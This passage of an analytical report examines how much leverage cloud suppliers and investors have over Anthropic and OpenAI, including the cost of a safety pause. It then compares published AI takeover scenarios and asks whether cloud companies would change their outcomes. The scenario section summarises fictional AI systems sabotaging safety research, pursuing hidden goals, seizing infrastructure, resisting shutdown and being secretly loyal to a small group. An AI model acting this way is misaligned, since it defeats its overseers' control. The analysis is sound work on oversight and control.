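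Suppose, again with invented figures, that a builder spends $40 billion on a data center designed for one lab. The center is worth $50 billion to the lab, which has no alternative, and $10 billion to anyone else. If the two bargain over the rent after construction, the builder's outside option is $10 billion and a deal adds $40 billion in value. Under Nash's formula, the builder gets $30 billion and so loses $10 billion. A builder who foresaw this would refuse to start. If the lab promises before construction to pay $45 billion, the builder can go ahead and each side gains $5 billion.

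Minimum commitments solve this problem for the suppliers. Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by the end of June it had committed to about $321.4 billion of future leases (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*). Other companies use Anthropic's promise to pay to raise money for the buildings and chips.

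The promise shifts much of the risk to the lab. The lab also makes investments that are worth less with another supplier, such as software written for a particular chip. Those investments weaken its bargaining position when it needs more capacity or a contract comes up for renewal.

Amazon would also be vulnerable if Anthropic or OpenAI left, because of its investment in its own Trainium chips. It can rent Nvidia's chips to almost anyone, but for Trainium it needs large customers willing to write software for the chips. Anthropic and OpenAI have both agreed to use gigawatts of Trainium capacity. If either left, Amazon would have trouble finding another customer of that size, although it could use some of the chips for its own models.

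### How far the labs have spread their compute

Sean calculates that the minimum payments Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft made up about 31% of all the compute and infrastructure it had signed for by early November. Most of the rest is with other suppliers, including SpaceXAI, Broadcom, Lambda and Nscale. Once all of SpaceXAI's capacity is running, it will cost Anthropic about $37 billion a year, slightly more than the three hyperscalers' combined minimums, which Sean estimates at about $34 billion a year.

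Anthropic has also started to secure its own data centers under a program called Anthropic Direct. According to Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, partners provide the land, power and buildings, and Anthropic leases the equipment for five years at a total rent of $125.2 billion before interest. Anthropic expects the program to take a growing share of its spending.

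OpenAI's commitments look similarly spread across suppliers. Its $250 billion Azure commitment and $138 billion of AWS contracts add up to about 32% of the $1.2 trillion in infrastructure obligations that PitchBook estimates. Oracle and other suppliers account for most of the rest. This comparison is rough, because OpenAI has already spent some of the money and PitchBook may have counted the contracts differently.

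A long list of suppliers can make a lab look more independent than it is. Some of the capacity Anthropic gets from companies other than Google still depends on Google's TPUs. For example, Cape Fear Advisors found that a financing company bought TPUs and leases them to Anthropic. The financing company has about $35 billion of debt, of which Broadcom guarantees $29 billion. Leasing chips this way protects Anthropic if Google's data centers are late, but not if Google cannot supply enough TPUs.

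Moving work between kinds of chip is also difficult. Anthropic uses Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs and graphics chips from Nvidia and AMD. It told investors that the software dividing work among them took "years of significant investment to build", Forlini reports. A lab that starts with one kind of chip would need to develop much of the same software before it could switch to another. Anthropic already has this software, so it can probably move a task between its four kinds of chip much faster, though it has not said how long a large move would take. Even changing clouds can be slow, as OpenAI's move to Azure showed.

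Walking away also requires spare capacity elsewhere. Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026, which was more than its average quarterly minimum commitment to Google (about $4.1 billion) and nearly twice its average for Amazon. So Anthropic can find a lot of compute outside its long-term contracts. But *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that the company told investors this compute cost "significantly more" than comparable long-term capacity. Mostly because of that higher price, Anthropic's compute bill rose from 48 to 58 cents per dollar of revenue in one quarter.

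Much of the short-term compute may have come from one seller. SpaceX, which owns SpaceXAI, earned $5.0 billion in the quarter from an unnamed customer that Bloomberg reported was Anthropic. If so, Anthropic has already used its best emergency supplier and could not turn to it again for the same chips if Amazon or Google cut back.

### What the cloud companies would lose

Microsoft received $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, about 7% of the $331.8 billion total reported in Xinhua's *Microsoft Q4 revenue rises 18 pct* (2026). Its net income that year was $133.7 billion, so losing OpenAI would not have threatened its survival. However, OpenAI's share of Microsoft's revenue rose to 11% in the following quarter.

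OpenAI matters much more to Microsoft's AI business. 第一财经's *微软AI收入高度依赖OpenAI* (2026), a Chinese business report, estimates that OpenAI supplies about 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue. The estimate is plausible. Nadella said AI revenue was running at about $37 billion a year by the end of March, according to 界面's *微软最新披露显示其AI业务收入主要来自OpenAI* (2026), another Chinese report. Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI is 65% of that figure. AI revenue for the whole fiscal year was probably lower because sales were growing, which would make OpenAI's share higher. But Microsoft may not count OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments as AI revenue, in which case the share is smaller.

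OpenAI also owed Microsoft $6.0 billion on June 30, according to Microsoft's annual filing (reported in Prior, 2026, *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI*). That is about three months of Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI at the year's average rate. If the two companies suddenly split, Microsoft would have to collect the debt from a lab that had just lost its main supplier.

The table combines the labs' commitments with the value of the investors' stakes. It values Microsoft's stake at OpenAI's March 2026 valuation, and Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic at the $83 offering price. Amazon's figure includes the notes it has not yet converted.

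| Cloud company and lab | Business from the lab | Share of the cloud company's backlog | Value of the stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $24.1 billion of revenue in fiscal 2026 | About 45% in December 2025 | About $213 billion |
| Amazon and Anthropic | At least $110 billion over ten years | Equal to about 19% of AWS's in September 2026 | About $290 billion |
| Amazon and OpenAI | About $138 billion in two contracts | Up to about 24% of AWS's | $50 billion invested |
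| Google and Anthropic | At least $121.3 billion to July 2033 | No comparable figure | About $147 billion |

Anthropic and OpenAI could account for up to 43% of AWS's backlog of about $578 billion. The true share is somewhat lower if OpenAI has already used part of its first contract.

A backlog also overstates what a cloud company would lose if a lab left, because the company could sell the capacity to someone else. While compute is scarce, Amazon might charge a new customer more. If demand for AI fell, Amazon would find it much harder to replace a lab, but the lab would also be least able to pay. So the cloud companies can most easily replace a lab during a shortage, when the labs most want more chips.

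The equity stakes are harder to replace. Amazon's holding in Anthropic is worth about sixteen times the $18 billion Amazon had invested by June, so Amazon has a lot to lose by damaging Anthropic. Microsoft's reported earnings depend less on its stake in OpenAI, which added about $0.5 billion to net income in the quarter to June.

Microsoft also has a better outside option than one would expect from its revenue. Its license to OpenAI's models runs through 2032 whether or not OpenAI buys more compute, and Microsoft has started to train its own models. Google's position is even stronger because it already has leading models of its own and can run them on the same TPUs it sells to Anthropic. Amazon probably has the weakest outside option of the three, because it has more at stake with Anthropic and its own models are less competitive.

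### Anthropic's reserves

At the end of September 2026, Anthropic held $131.9 billion, made up of $95.6 billion in cash and $36.3 billion in short-term investments. Sean reports that it could also borrow $14.8 billion under existing credit lines. *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) says that even in June, only two companies other than banks, Google and Berkshire Hathaway, had more cash than Anthropic.

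The public offering nearly doubled these reserves. Anthropic (2026) announced that it had received about $91.6 billion from the offering and another $26.0 billion from a private sale of shares to seven companies, including Google and Microsoft. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), it expected to keep about $117 billion after fees and expenses. Together with September's reserves, that makes about $249 billion, of which Google and the chip company AMD had already promised $12.5 billion, subject to conditions.

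### What a pause would cost Anthropic

Suppose Anthropic finds a serious safety problem on October 1, 2026. It stops training new models and withdraws its newest one, but keeps selling older versions of Claude. No investor objects. Some customers leave because they want a better model, and revenue falls for one or two quarters before returning to its previous level.

Anthropic's customers could leave quickly. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Many of them can reduce their use or end their contracts with little or no notice. As of June, customers had firmly committed to about $10.8 billion of future purchases, less than the $17.0 billion Anthropic earned in the third quarter alone.

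Anthropic has made much firmer promises to its suppliers. Its November 2 filing listed $69.8 billion of commitments due in the twelve months after September 30, and an amendment eight days later raised the total to $70.7 billion. Cape Fear Advisors found that only about $4.3 billion of the earlier figure was conditional or cancellable.

The calculation below covers those twelve months and makes four assumptions:

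1. Without a pause, revenue stays at $17.0 billion a quarter, or $68.0 billion for the year.
2. Anthropic pays the full $70.7 billion to suppliers in every case.
3. Its other costs are $5.7 billion a quarter, or $22.8 billion for the year. This is what remains of its third-quarter expenses after subtracting compute and a $2.0 billion charge that did not use cash.
4. It buys no additional compute and raises no money beyond the share offering.

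| Case | Revenue | Payments and other costs | Change in cash | Cash left without the offering | Cash left with the offering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | $68.0 billion | $93.5 billion | −$25.5 billion | $106.4 billion | $223.4 billion |
| Half of revenue lost for one quarter | $59.5 billion | $93.5 billion | −$34.0 billion | $97.9 billion | $214.9 billion |
| Half of revenue lost for two quarters | $51.0 billion | $93.5 billion | −$42.5 billion | $89.4 billion | $206.4 billion |
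| All revenue lost for two quarters | $34.0 billion | $93.5 billion | −$59.5 billion | $72.4 billion | $189.4 billion |

Anthropic can pay its bills in every case, even without the money from the offering. Losing half its revenue for six months costs $17.0 billion, or about 7% of its reserves after the offering. The starting assumption is also pessimistic. Cape Fear Advisors estimates that revenue over the same four quarters would be $81.7 billion if growth kept slowing and $193.6 billion if it held at the third quarter's pace. With faster growth, Anthropic would lose more sales during a pause but would also have more cash.

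The fixed payments still make the pause much more expensive. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that serving customers took less than a third of Anthropic's $8.9 billion compute bill in the first half of 2026, and that most of the bill went to research and development. If a pause left two-thirds of its compute idle and Anthropic paid only for what it used, it would save about $11.8 billion a quarter, or $23.6 billion over two quarters, against $17.0 billion of lost revenue. The pause would then leave Anthropic $6.6 billion better off in the short term, rather than $17.0 billion worse off as under its actual contracts.

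This comparison somewhat overstates the penalty. Anthropic would use some of the idle chips to study the safety problem, and those chips would cost money under either arrangement. It could also use some to serve customers instead of buying more short-term compute. The table omits that saving because it includes only payments Anthropic had already promised.

Anthropic could also delay some payments. Rijo found that it can pay rent to Broadcom with up to $42 billion of notes, on which interest accumulates instead of falling due in cash. At 9% interest compounded yearly, $1 billion of rent postponed for five years would grow to about $1.54 billion. This is expensive, but it would help if Anthropic were short of cash.

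The bigger danger comes after the first year. Anthropic expects $451.6 billion of its commitments to come due before the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Subtracting the first year's $70.7 billion leaves an average of about $117 billion a year for the remaining three and a quarter years. If revenue stayed at $68 billion and other costs did not change, Anthropic would lose about $72 billion a year, and the $206.4 billion left after a two-quarter pause would run out in 2030. Anthropic could make that money last longer by canceling some contracts, since about $213.8 billion of its commitments are conditional or cancelable, and nearly all of those payments are due after September 2027.

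Anthropic can easily afford to lose sales for six months, but not to stop growing for several years. What competitors do during a pause therefore matters more than how long it lasts. If they pause too, most customers will have no better model to switch to. If they release stronger models, Anthropic may never return to its earlier growth, which would leave it with orders for far more compute than it can pay for.

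Dario Amodei said in December 2025 that Anthropic protects itself against slow growth by planning its compute purchases around a revenue scenario near the 10th percentile. It expects revenue to be higher than that about nine times out of ten. The margin this leaves for weak demand can also pay for a pause, but a pause during a slump would be much harder to afford because the slump would already be using up the margin.

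Anthropic might not pause development even though it has the money to do so. Mowshowitz interprets its October filing to mean that the company will not slow frontier model development on its own, and that most such measures have to apply to the whole industry. On that reading, competition is a greater obstacle to a pause than Amazon or Google.

OpenAI's position is harder to calculate, because it has not published how much cash it has or a full schedule of its payments. It raised $122 billion early in 2026 but was still losing money. PitchBook estimates that OpenAI has committed to spend $15 billion on compute in 2026. Microsoft recorded $10 billion of revenue from OpenAI in a single quarter, so PitchBook's estimate is either too low or leaves out much of what OpenAI buys beyond its commitments. A pause in 2028, when PitchBook expects $80 billion of committed spending, would be far more dangerous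 for OpenAI than one in 2026.

### Who depends on whom

Anthropic has warned investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft need compute for their own AI products and could "prioritize their own compute needs", Forlini reports. A lab without chips has nothing to sell, while Microsoft would still have about nine-tenths of its revenue without OpenAI. The labs therefore depend on the cloud companies for their survival. The case that they depend on any one supplier is weaker, because both labs have placed most of their commitments outside these three companies, which also compete with one another for the labs' business.

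Mutual dependence, which others emphasize, does not give the two sides equal bargaining power. Amazon has a stake worth about $290 billion to protect, and Microsoft gets most of its AI revenue from OpenAI, so neither can harm its partner without losing a lot itself. But in Nash's formula, the lab's share minus the cloud company's share is *a* − *b*, the difference between their outside options. If a break would cost each side another $50 billion, both have a stronger reason to agree, but the division of the gains does not change. Mutual dependence therefore explains why these companies rarely part, but does little to explain which of them gets its way.

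The labs may also have become too large for their suppliers to abandon. According to AIStockWire, OpenAI and Anthropic account for 89% of the $1.57 trillion of AI compute contracts it tracks. If Bloomberg identified SpaceX's customer correctly, Anthropic provided about 35% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter. Suppliers and lenders that depend this heavily on a lab would probably rather postpone its payments than let it fail.

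A lab that asked its suppliers to postpone payments during a training pause would be asking them to finance the pause. The suppliers could ask for something in return, and they would want the lab to earn money again as soon as possible. They would therefore have a reason to demand that it resume training or release a model, and the lab would have little power to refuse.

The smaller suppliers might also fail before the labs did. Anthropic warned investors that some of its providers depend on outside financing and might deliver capacity late or not at all if lenders withdrew. About $34.9 billion of its commitment to Lambda ends if Lambda cannot secure a lease for its facility. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, wrote in October that debt markets had almost entirely closed to companies without substantial revenue from outside AI data centers. Musk competes with those companies and had an interest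 in describing them as weak, but Anthropic disclosed the same risk. Amazon, Google and Microsoft can pay for data centers from their other businesses. In a financial crisis, the labs could therefore lose many of the alternative suppliers that now strengthen their position, just when they needed the three hyperscalers to be patient.

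## How published takeover scenarios portray the labs' investors and suppliers

Takeover scenarios often mention investors and data centers, but hardly ever show an investor or a cloud company making a decision. In the scenarios that describe their turning points in most detail, government officials make the decisive choice (the branch point), sometimes together with the lab's leaders.

### A lab with its own data centers

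*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American lab, OpenBrain, from 2025 until October 2027, when the story splits into two endings. In one, AI kills nearly everyone in 2030. In the other, humans keep control, although a small committee holds most of the power. Daniel Kokotajlo, the first author, used to work at OpenAI.

In *AI 2027*, the fictional lab OpenBrain starts out with far more control over its compute than OpenAI or Anthropic has. In late 2025 it is "building the biggest datacenters the world has ever seen", and its rivals spend heavily on their own. The main text names no cloud company that rents computers to OpenBrain. *AI 2027* says it uses an invented lab "to avoid singling out any one existing company", which explains the made-up name but not why the lab builds its own data centers.

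AI 2027 says little about who funds OpenBrain. Its figures for 2026 give the company $35 billion of revenue and $40 billion of compute costs, a shortfall of at least $5 billion before staff pay, and the main text does not say who covers it. The investors who do appear are eager to invest. After OpenBrain releases a cheap model in July 2027, they put billions into start-ups that build products on other companies' models.

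OpenBrain also makes choices that an investor might have disputed. It keeps two generations of its best model for its own research instead of selling them, and it releases a cheaper version only when rivals start to catch up. No shareholder complains about the lost sales. OpenBrain's board of directors appears only in a comparison. By September 2027 the lab's employees can barely follow what their AI systems are doing, and AI 2027 likens this to the board's relationship with the company. The comparison suggests that the directors supervise the lab mostly in name.

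AI 2027 gives the government a large role because the executive branch is "basically the only actor that can stop them now", so OpenBrain keeps it informed. In October 2027 someone leaks a memo warning that the newest model, Agent-4, may be working against the company. The government then sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders. The White House also considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive but drops the idea after employees protest. The protest resembles the revolt that brought Altman back to OpenAI in 2023, except that no investor offers the employees jobs.

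In AI 2027, the committee decides whether OpenBrain should keep using Agent-4. It votes 6–4 to slow down in one ending and 6–4 to continue in the other, so two members changing their votes would switch the ending. AI 2027 does not mention an investor or a supplier among the committee's members.

### Investors and compute owners in the two endings

In *AI 2027*, after the vote to slow down, the President invokes the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the US government direct private industry for national defense. The President uses it to shut down the most advanced AI projects of five trailing American companies and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain, whose share of the world's AI compute rises from 20% to 50%. The companies' leaders agree to "support, rather than resist" the plan in exchange for concessions, including a place in the project.

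The enlarged Oversight Committee is the closest the story comes to showing compute owners with bargaining power. Its members are five to ten officials and five to ten technology executives from OpenBrain and the companies OpenBrain has absorbed. If Google were one of those companies, a Google executive might get a seat, but Google would have earned it by giving up its own AI project, not by supplying or financing OpenBrain.

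In the slowdown ending, investors also get rich without gaining control. AI investments turn millionaires into billionaires and billionaires into trillionaires, but even the richest rank below "the tiny circle of people who actually control the AIs".

In the *AI 2027* ending where OpenBrain continues, investors speed up AI's expansion, and nobody with money at stake asks OpenBrain to stop. Wall Street puts trillions of dollars into zones where AI systems run the factories, and early investors make so much money that other places readily accept more zones.

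### The authors' own forecast of who owns the computers

Labs rent most of their compute, and Romeo Dean, who co-wrote the scenario, covered this in a supplement. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) lists the owners of AI compute separately from its users, and gives Microsoft renting to OpenAI and Amazon renting to Anthropic as examples.

Dean expected Microsoft, Google and Amazon each to own 18% of the world's AI compute by the end of 2027, or 54% together. The leading lab, OpenAI in Dean's example, would own about 6% and use about 20%. Even if it used everything it owned, it would still rent about 70% of its compute when the story reaches its crisis.

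The supplement and the story also differ on timing. Dean expected the leading lab to decide on its own data centers in late 2026 and during 2027, but in the story OpenBrain is already building them in late 2025. The two accounts are consistent if "OpenBrain" stands for a lab and its cloud partner combined. The supplement is closer to how OpenAI and Anthropic work, since both still mostly rented their compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026).

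Dean's financial forecast may help explain why the story includes so little about funding. Dean forecasts that the leading lab will have revenue of $45 billion in 2026 and $140 billion in 2027, and compute costs of $40 billion and $100 billion. The 2026 revenue forecast is higher than the story's figure. By Dean's numbers, the lab could pay for its compute from revenue by the time of the committee's vote and would need investors mainly to grow faster.

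The notes added to AI 2027 during 2025 are about when AI will reach various levels of ability. They do not change who owns the data centers or finances OpenBrain in the scenario.

### A 2026 scenario in which labs need investors

Investors have more influence in *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), another AI Futures Project scenario. In it, OpenBrain has two American rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, which are only a month behind. All three compete for customers and investment.

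In one published scenario, executives at the labs argue in the spring of 2027 about whether to release their newest models. Some say the engineers need more time to fix problems. Others say the first lab to release will attract the revenue and investment that labs need to keep adding energy and compute, and they win the argument. NeuroMorph's model then removes a safety check from a hospital's medication software, and four patients die.

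This is the clearest case in these scenarios of outside money changing a lab's decision about safety. The executives act on what they expect investors to reward, though no investor demands the release or threatens to withhold anything.

In a discussion after the story, its author, identified only as Steven, says he expects a "race to market in order to acquire capital" to put powerful models into public use sooner. He thinks this probably reduces the overall danger, because people notice what AI can do and demand oversight. In the story, hospital deaths prompt Congress and the White House to act.

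Shareholders appear again when Elaris absorbs NeuroMorph, whose owners receive 40% of the combined company. Large mergers usually require shareholders' approval, but the story mentions no vote. The owners of data centers get even less attention. The President orders OpenBrain to shut down Agent-4 and then has most of its compute sold to Elaris. The United States offers 15% of its AI compute to other governments. Under a later treaty, about 90% of the world's AI compute is switched off for several months. If Dean's forecast is right, Microsoft, Amazon and Google would own much of that equipment, yet nobody in the story has to negotiate with them.

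In his comments on this scenario, Kokotajlo admits a flaw in the earlier *AI 2027* that is unrelated to investors. He now considers it unrealistic that Agent-4 lets people shut it down without a fight in the slowdown ending.

### Other scenarios and related reports

*How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years* (Clymer, 2025) is a story about an AI model, U3, that takes over most of the research at the company that made it and secretly develops its own goals. People worry about what U3 is thinking, but the company largely ignores them because of competition from other companies and countries. U3 later gains control of the company's infrastructure. The commercial pressure in this story comes from rivals, whereas the executives in the AI Futures Project scenario are also thinking about investors.

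*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, analyzes how a small group could seize power using AI systems that are secretly loyal to it or AI abilities that nobody else can use. Its main concern is the leaders of AI projects, governments and armed forces. The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* describes a similar danger, in which a few executives and security staff secretly train the lab's models to obey them. Even an investor with a large shareholding would need help from people with access to the training to carry out such a plot.

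*Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024) predicts that the US government will take charge of advanced AI through a national effort called "The Project". The essay suggests this might be a joint venture between the government, the labs and the large cloud companies, with the government in the lead.

The essay also treats the cloud companies' climate pledges as an obstacle, because Aschenbrenner wanted natural gas to power new data centers. Here the suppliers' preferences limit what a lab can build, although the dispute is about energy and not about how to train or release a model.

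According to *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026), most of Aschenbrenner's political predictions had not come true by May 21, 2026. The labs had not merged voluntarily, Congress had not provided trillions of dollars, and the government had not used the Defense Production Act for a national AI project. Some of the predictions have deadlines in 2027 or 2028. Three weeks after May 21, the government forced Anthropic to take two models offline, so officials can intervene without taking over the whole industry.

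In July 2026 Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which describes what they think should happen. The main bargain is a deal between the US and Chinese governments that both can verify, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 after about a decade of cautious work, according to Rodriguez and Cox. Several companies in several countries would develop AI slowly and be open about everything except the models' weights, Axios' *First look* (2026) reports. Lawfare describes the method as "scenario scrutiny", or testing a policy by writing out in detail how it would work.

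A scenario about Europe does treat owning data centers as a source of power. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which draws heavily on Dean's, argues that foreign companies and governments would hesitate to cut off a continent that owned a meaningful share of the world's compute. This resembles the argument that hyperscalers have leverage over labs, with a continent as the owner instead of a company.

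### The answers compared

The table asks the same questions of each scenario. A dash marks an unsettled answer.

| Scenario | Who owns the data centers | Who finances the lab | Who decides at the branch point | Who could stop a training run | Does an investor or supplier refuse anything? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | OpenBrain, which also gets most of its rivals' compute | Not stated | Oversight Committee, 6–4 to slow down | The committee or the executive branch | No, but rivals obtain concessions for their compute |
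| *AI 2027*, race ending | OpenBrain | Not stated; Wall Street later funds AI-run factories | Oversight Committee, 6–4 to continue | The committee or the executive branch, until the AI has too much power | No |
| AI Futures Project, 2026 | The labs | Customers and investors | The President | The President | No, but the need for money hastens releases |
| Clymer | U3's creators | – | The lab, which largely ignores warnings | – | – |
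| Aschenbrenner | Technology companies, and later perhaps a joint venture | Technology companies, and later Congress | The US government | The US government | Climate pledges restrict the choice of energy |
| *AI 2040* | – | – | The US and Chinese governments | The two governments, through their deal | – |

### Who gets a seat in tabletop exercises

Some of these scenarios grew out of tabletop exercises, in which people play the main actors in a crisis and a facilitator works out what happens next. *AI 2027* drew on about 25 of them. The choice of roles matters because a supplier is unlikely to refuse a lab anything if nobody plays the supplier.

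In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Steven Adler describes an exercise facilitated by a member of the team behind the scenario. About a dozen people sat around a table, each playing a character with influence over AI development. One played the US President, another played the President's chief of staff, and a single player represented everyone who works on AI safety. Adler played the AI and rolled dice to determine its values. Each half-hour round represented a few months.

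Adler mentions no investor or cloud company but leaves most of the dozen roles unnamed, so someone may have played an investor or cloud company. Another similar session had players for the leading labs, the safety community and Europe. A different game about an AI race includes Microsoft and Google's parent company, Alphabet, but casts them as AI developers. A player who runs Microsoft therefore competes with other labs and has no particular reason to think about Microsoft's contract with OpenAI.

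The research organization RAND leaves companies further in the background. RAND's *Infinite Potential* reports on four runs of an exercise in which rogue AI agents launch a worldwide cyberattack. The participants play senior members of the National Security Council and recommend a response to the President. In *Infinite Potential*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) summarize six runs of another exercise in the series, in which participants also advise the President. Everyone plays an official, which makes sense because RAND wanted to learn how the government should prepare. But this format cannot show much about what a cloud company would do if officials asked it to cut off a customer.

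### Three meanings of an autonomous lab

The objection that these scenarios treat labs as autonomous could mean that they leave out investors, merge the lab with its cloud supplier, or let the lab make the decisive choice. Only some of these criticisms are accurate.

In *AI 2027*, investors provide money and grow rich but have little part in the lab's decisions. But in the AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario, the labs release their models early because they hope to attract investment. Aschenbrenner also gives the cloud companies a role.

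In both stories about OpenBrain, the lab owns its machines, so no outside company can refuse it compute or profit from keeping those machines busy. This describes Google better than it describes OpenAI or Anthropic, since Google has its own AI lab and its own data centers. But the stories leave out a possible conflict even in Google's case, because a lab inside a hyperscaler may also ask for chips and be refused. Epoch AI points out that much of Google's compute is not available to its lab, Google DeepMind, because Google rents it to other companies or needs it for other purposes.

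The objection is wrong if it means the lab alone makes the decisive choice. In the stories about OpenBrain, a committee that includes government officials votes on Agent-4, or the President orders the lab to shut it down. Aschenbrenner and *AI 2040* also give governments the leading role. Clymer's story fits the objection better, since the company itself decides to ignore the warnings about U3. The scenarios that give governments the most power make the lab less independent than the published contracts do, since Amazon and Google cannot order a pause.

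*AI 2027* gives reasons for the fictional name and for the government's power. It also states that its goal is "predictive accuracy", so its authors presumably considered the government more likely than an investor to determine the outcome. The 2026 scenario has several leading labs because its author saw several close competitors in the real world. Neither scenario's main text explicitly explains why investors and suppliers are kept out of the decisive scenes.

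The absence of investors and suppliers from a scenario is weak evidence of what its authors believe about corporate control. A writer may leave out a cloud company because it has no power, because it would probably agree with the lab, or because another character would slow down the story. A story can also differ from what its authors know. Dean's supplement describes a lab that rents most of its computers from companies such as Microsoft, but in the story it accompanies, the lab builds its own.

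## Whether the scenarios would end differently with the cloud companies in them

Adding a cloud company to *AI 2027* would probably not change the committee's vote on Agent-4, because the members already have strong reasons to continue and an investor would have little time to persuade them. But the company could affect how well a slowdown worked if the committee voted for one, since it would run the computers and might hold its own copy of an advanced model.

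### The committee's vote with a cloud investor present

Suppose OpenBrain, like OpenAI and Anthropic, rents most of its computers from a cloud company. This company owns about 15% of OpenBrain's shares, without voting rights, and OpenBrain owes it a large minimum payment every year. Everything else in October 2027 stays as written. Researchers suspect that Agent-4 is working against OpenBrain, a Chinese rival is two months behind, and ten committee members must decide whether to keep using the system.

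The investor would learn about the problem late. *AI 2027* limits knowledge of OpenBrain's strongest models to the people building them, its leaders and security staff, a few dozen officials and some Chinese spies. A cloud company could see how many chips OpenBrain was using, and probably whether the chips were training a model or running one, but not that Agent-4 was sabotaging safety research. It would most likely learn that when the New York Times published the leaked memo. If the cloud company had its own employees inside the lab, as Microsoft could at OpenAI, they might find out sooner. But OpenBrain's defense contract requires security clearances for anyone working on its models, so the government could keep those employees out.

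The investor has no seat on the committee and no vote on OpenBrain's directors. It could still call the members, lobby the White House, refuse to provide new capacity or offer jobs to OpenBrain's staff. It might also have a right to switch off the machines. Standard cloud contracts often let a provider suspend a customer who endangers its service, and running an AI system suspected of working against its owner might count as such a danger. But a large lab may have negotiated a contract without that right, and a cloud company that used it wrongly would risk a lawsuit and losing its biggest customer.

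The investor also has less money at stake in the vote than one might expect. OpenBrain doesn't sell Agent-4, so withdrawing it wouldn't reduce revenue at first. OpenBrain would also keep using the rented computers during a slowdown. In the slowdown ending, it uses them first to lock the shared memory that lets copies of Agent-4 coordinate, and later to return to Agent-3 and train a more transparent model, Safer-1.

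The investor's shares would lose value if a competitor overtook OpenBrain. But the investor would have a reason for caution that OpenBrain lacks, since a rogue AI system in its data centers might attack its other customers. It would probably support the compromise that OpenBrain's chief executive suggests, adding safety training and monitoring while proceeding at "almost-full-speed". OpenBrain does roughly this in the race ending, and the fixes don't work.

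Most of the investor's formal powers would take too long to use. Even Anthropic's contracts with SpaceXAI, which are easier to leave than its contract with Amazon, require 90 days' notice. By September 2027, Agent-4 makes a year of algorithmic progress every week. At that rate, OpenBrain would make about 13 years of progress during the notice period. In the race ending, it has superintelligence by December. Informal pressure is much faster, as Amazon's same-day warning to the Treasury Secretary about Fable 5 showed.

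A few calls could in principle reverse a 6–4 vote, because only two members would have to switch. But the summary of AI 2027 points out that the people deciding already "stand to lose a lot of power" if they slow down. If members vote for a slowdown anyway, a shareholder's possible losses are unlikely to change their minds. An investor frightened by the memo might be more persuasive, because it would be arguing against its apparent financial interest. Investors would therefore change the vote only occasionally, and sometimes toward a slowdown.

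### One supplier, several suppliers, or a lab inside a cloud company

If one cloud company supplied nearly all of OpenBrain's compute, as Microsoft did for OpenAI in 2023, it could enforce the committee's decision by itself. In August 2027, government and OpenBrain officials agree on an emergency shutdown system for data centers. The supplier's engineers would presumably operate that system, and they could cut the power even if OpenBrain's managers ignored the vote or Agent-4 kept OpenBrain's staff from carrying it out.

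When an AI developer has several suppliers, each controls only part of its compute. If OpenBrain rented equal amounts from four companies and one withdrew, it would lose a quarter of its capacity, which would slow its experiments but not stop its AI systems from working. In June 2027, running 250,000 copies of Agent-3 takes only 6% of OpenBrain's compute, so even if three of the four suppliers withdrew, those copies would need 24% of what remained.

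The supplier that hosts the main training run could cause more delay than its share of the compute suggests. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) rates training as much harder to move than other AI work, because the chips must stay closely synchronized. But to be sure of a slowdown, a committee would still need every supplier's cooperation. Each supplier would also have less influence over the vote, since OpenBrain could ask the others for help.

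Google DeepMind is an example of a lab that belongs to a cloud company. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 DeepMind was using the equivalent of about 1.6 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, slightly fewer than OpenAI. The true figure could be from 1.0 million to 2.5 million, because outsiders don't know how much of Google's compute DeepMind gets.

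Google's management could order DeepMind to stop a training run the same day. DeepMind would not owe rent to an outside company for most of the idle chips, and Google could rent them to cloud customers. Anthropic is one of those customers, so a pause at DeepMind might speed up a competitor that Google partly owns.

If DeepMind's leaders wanted to stop and Google's wanted to continue, DeepMind also could not look for a more patient investor or threaten to take its business elsewhere. No independent supplier could refuse to run a dangerous model, either. Having the lab and the data centers in one company makes any decision, good or bad, easier to carry out.

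| | One dominant supplier | Several suppliers | Lab inside a cloud company |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the cloud company can learn | Nearly all the lab's compute use | Its own part of the lab's compute use | Anything its managers ask for |
| Who could stop the machines | The supplier, though perhaps in breach of contract | The suppliers, if they all agreed | The parent company's management |
| What a pause would cost | Minimum payments to one company | Minimum payments to several companies | Delayed products, partly offset by renting out the chips |
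| How a slowdown could fail | The supplier continues with models it has licensed | One supplier keeps serving the lab | Management changes its mind, and no outsider can object |

### What a cloud company can see and enforce

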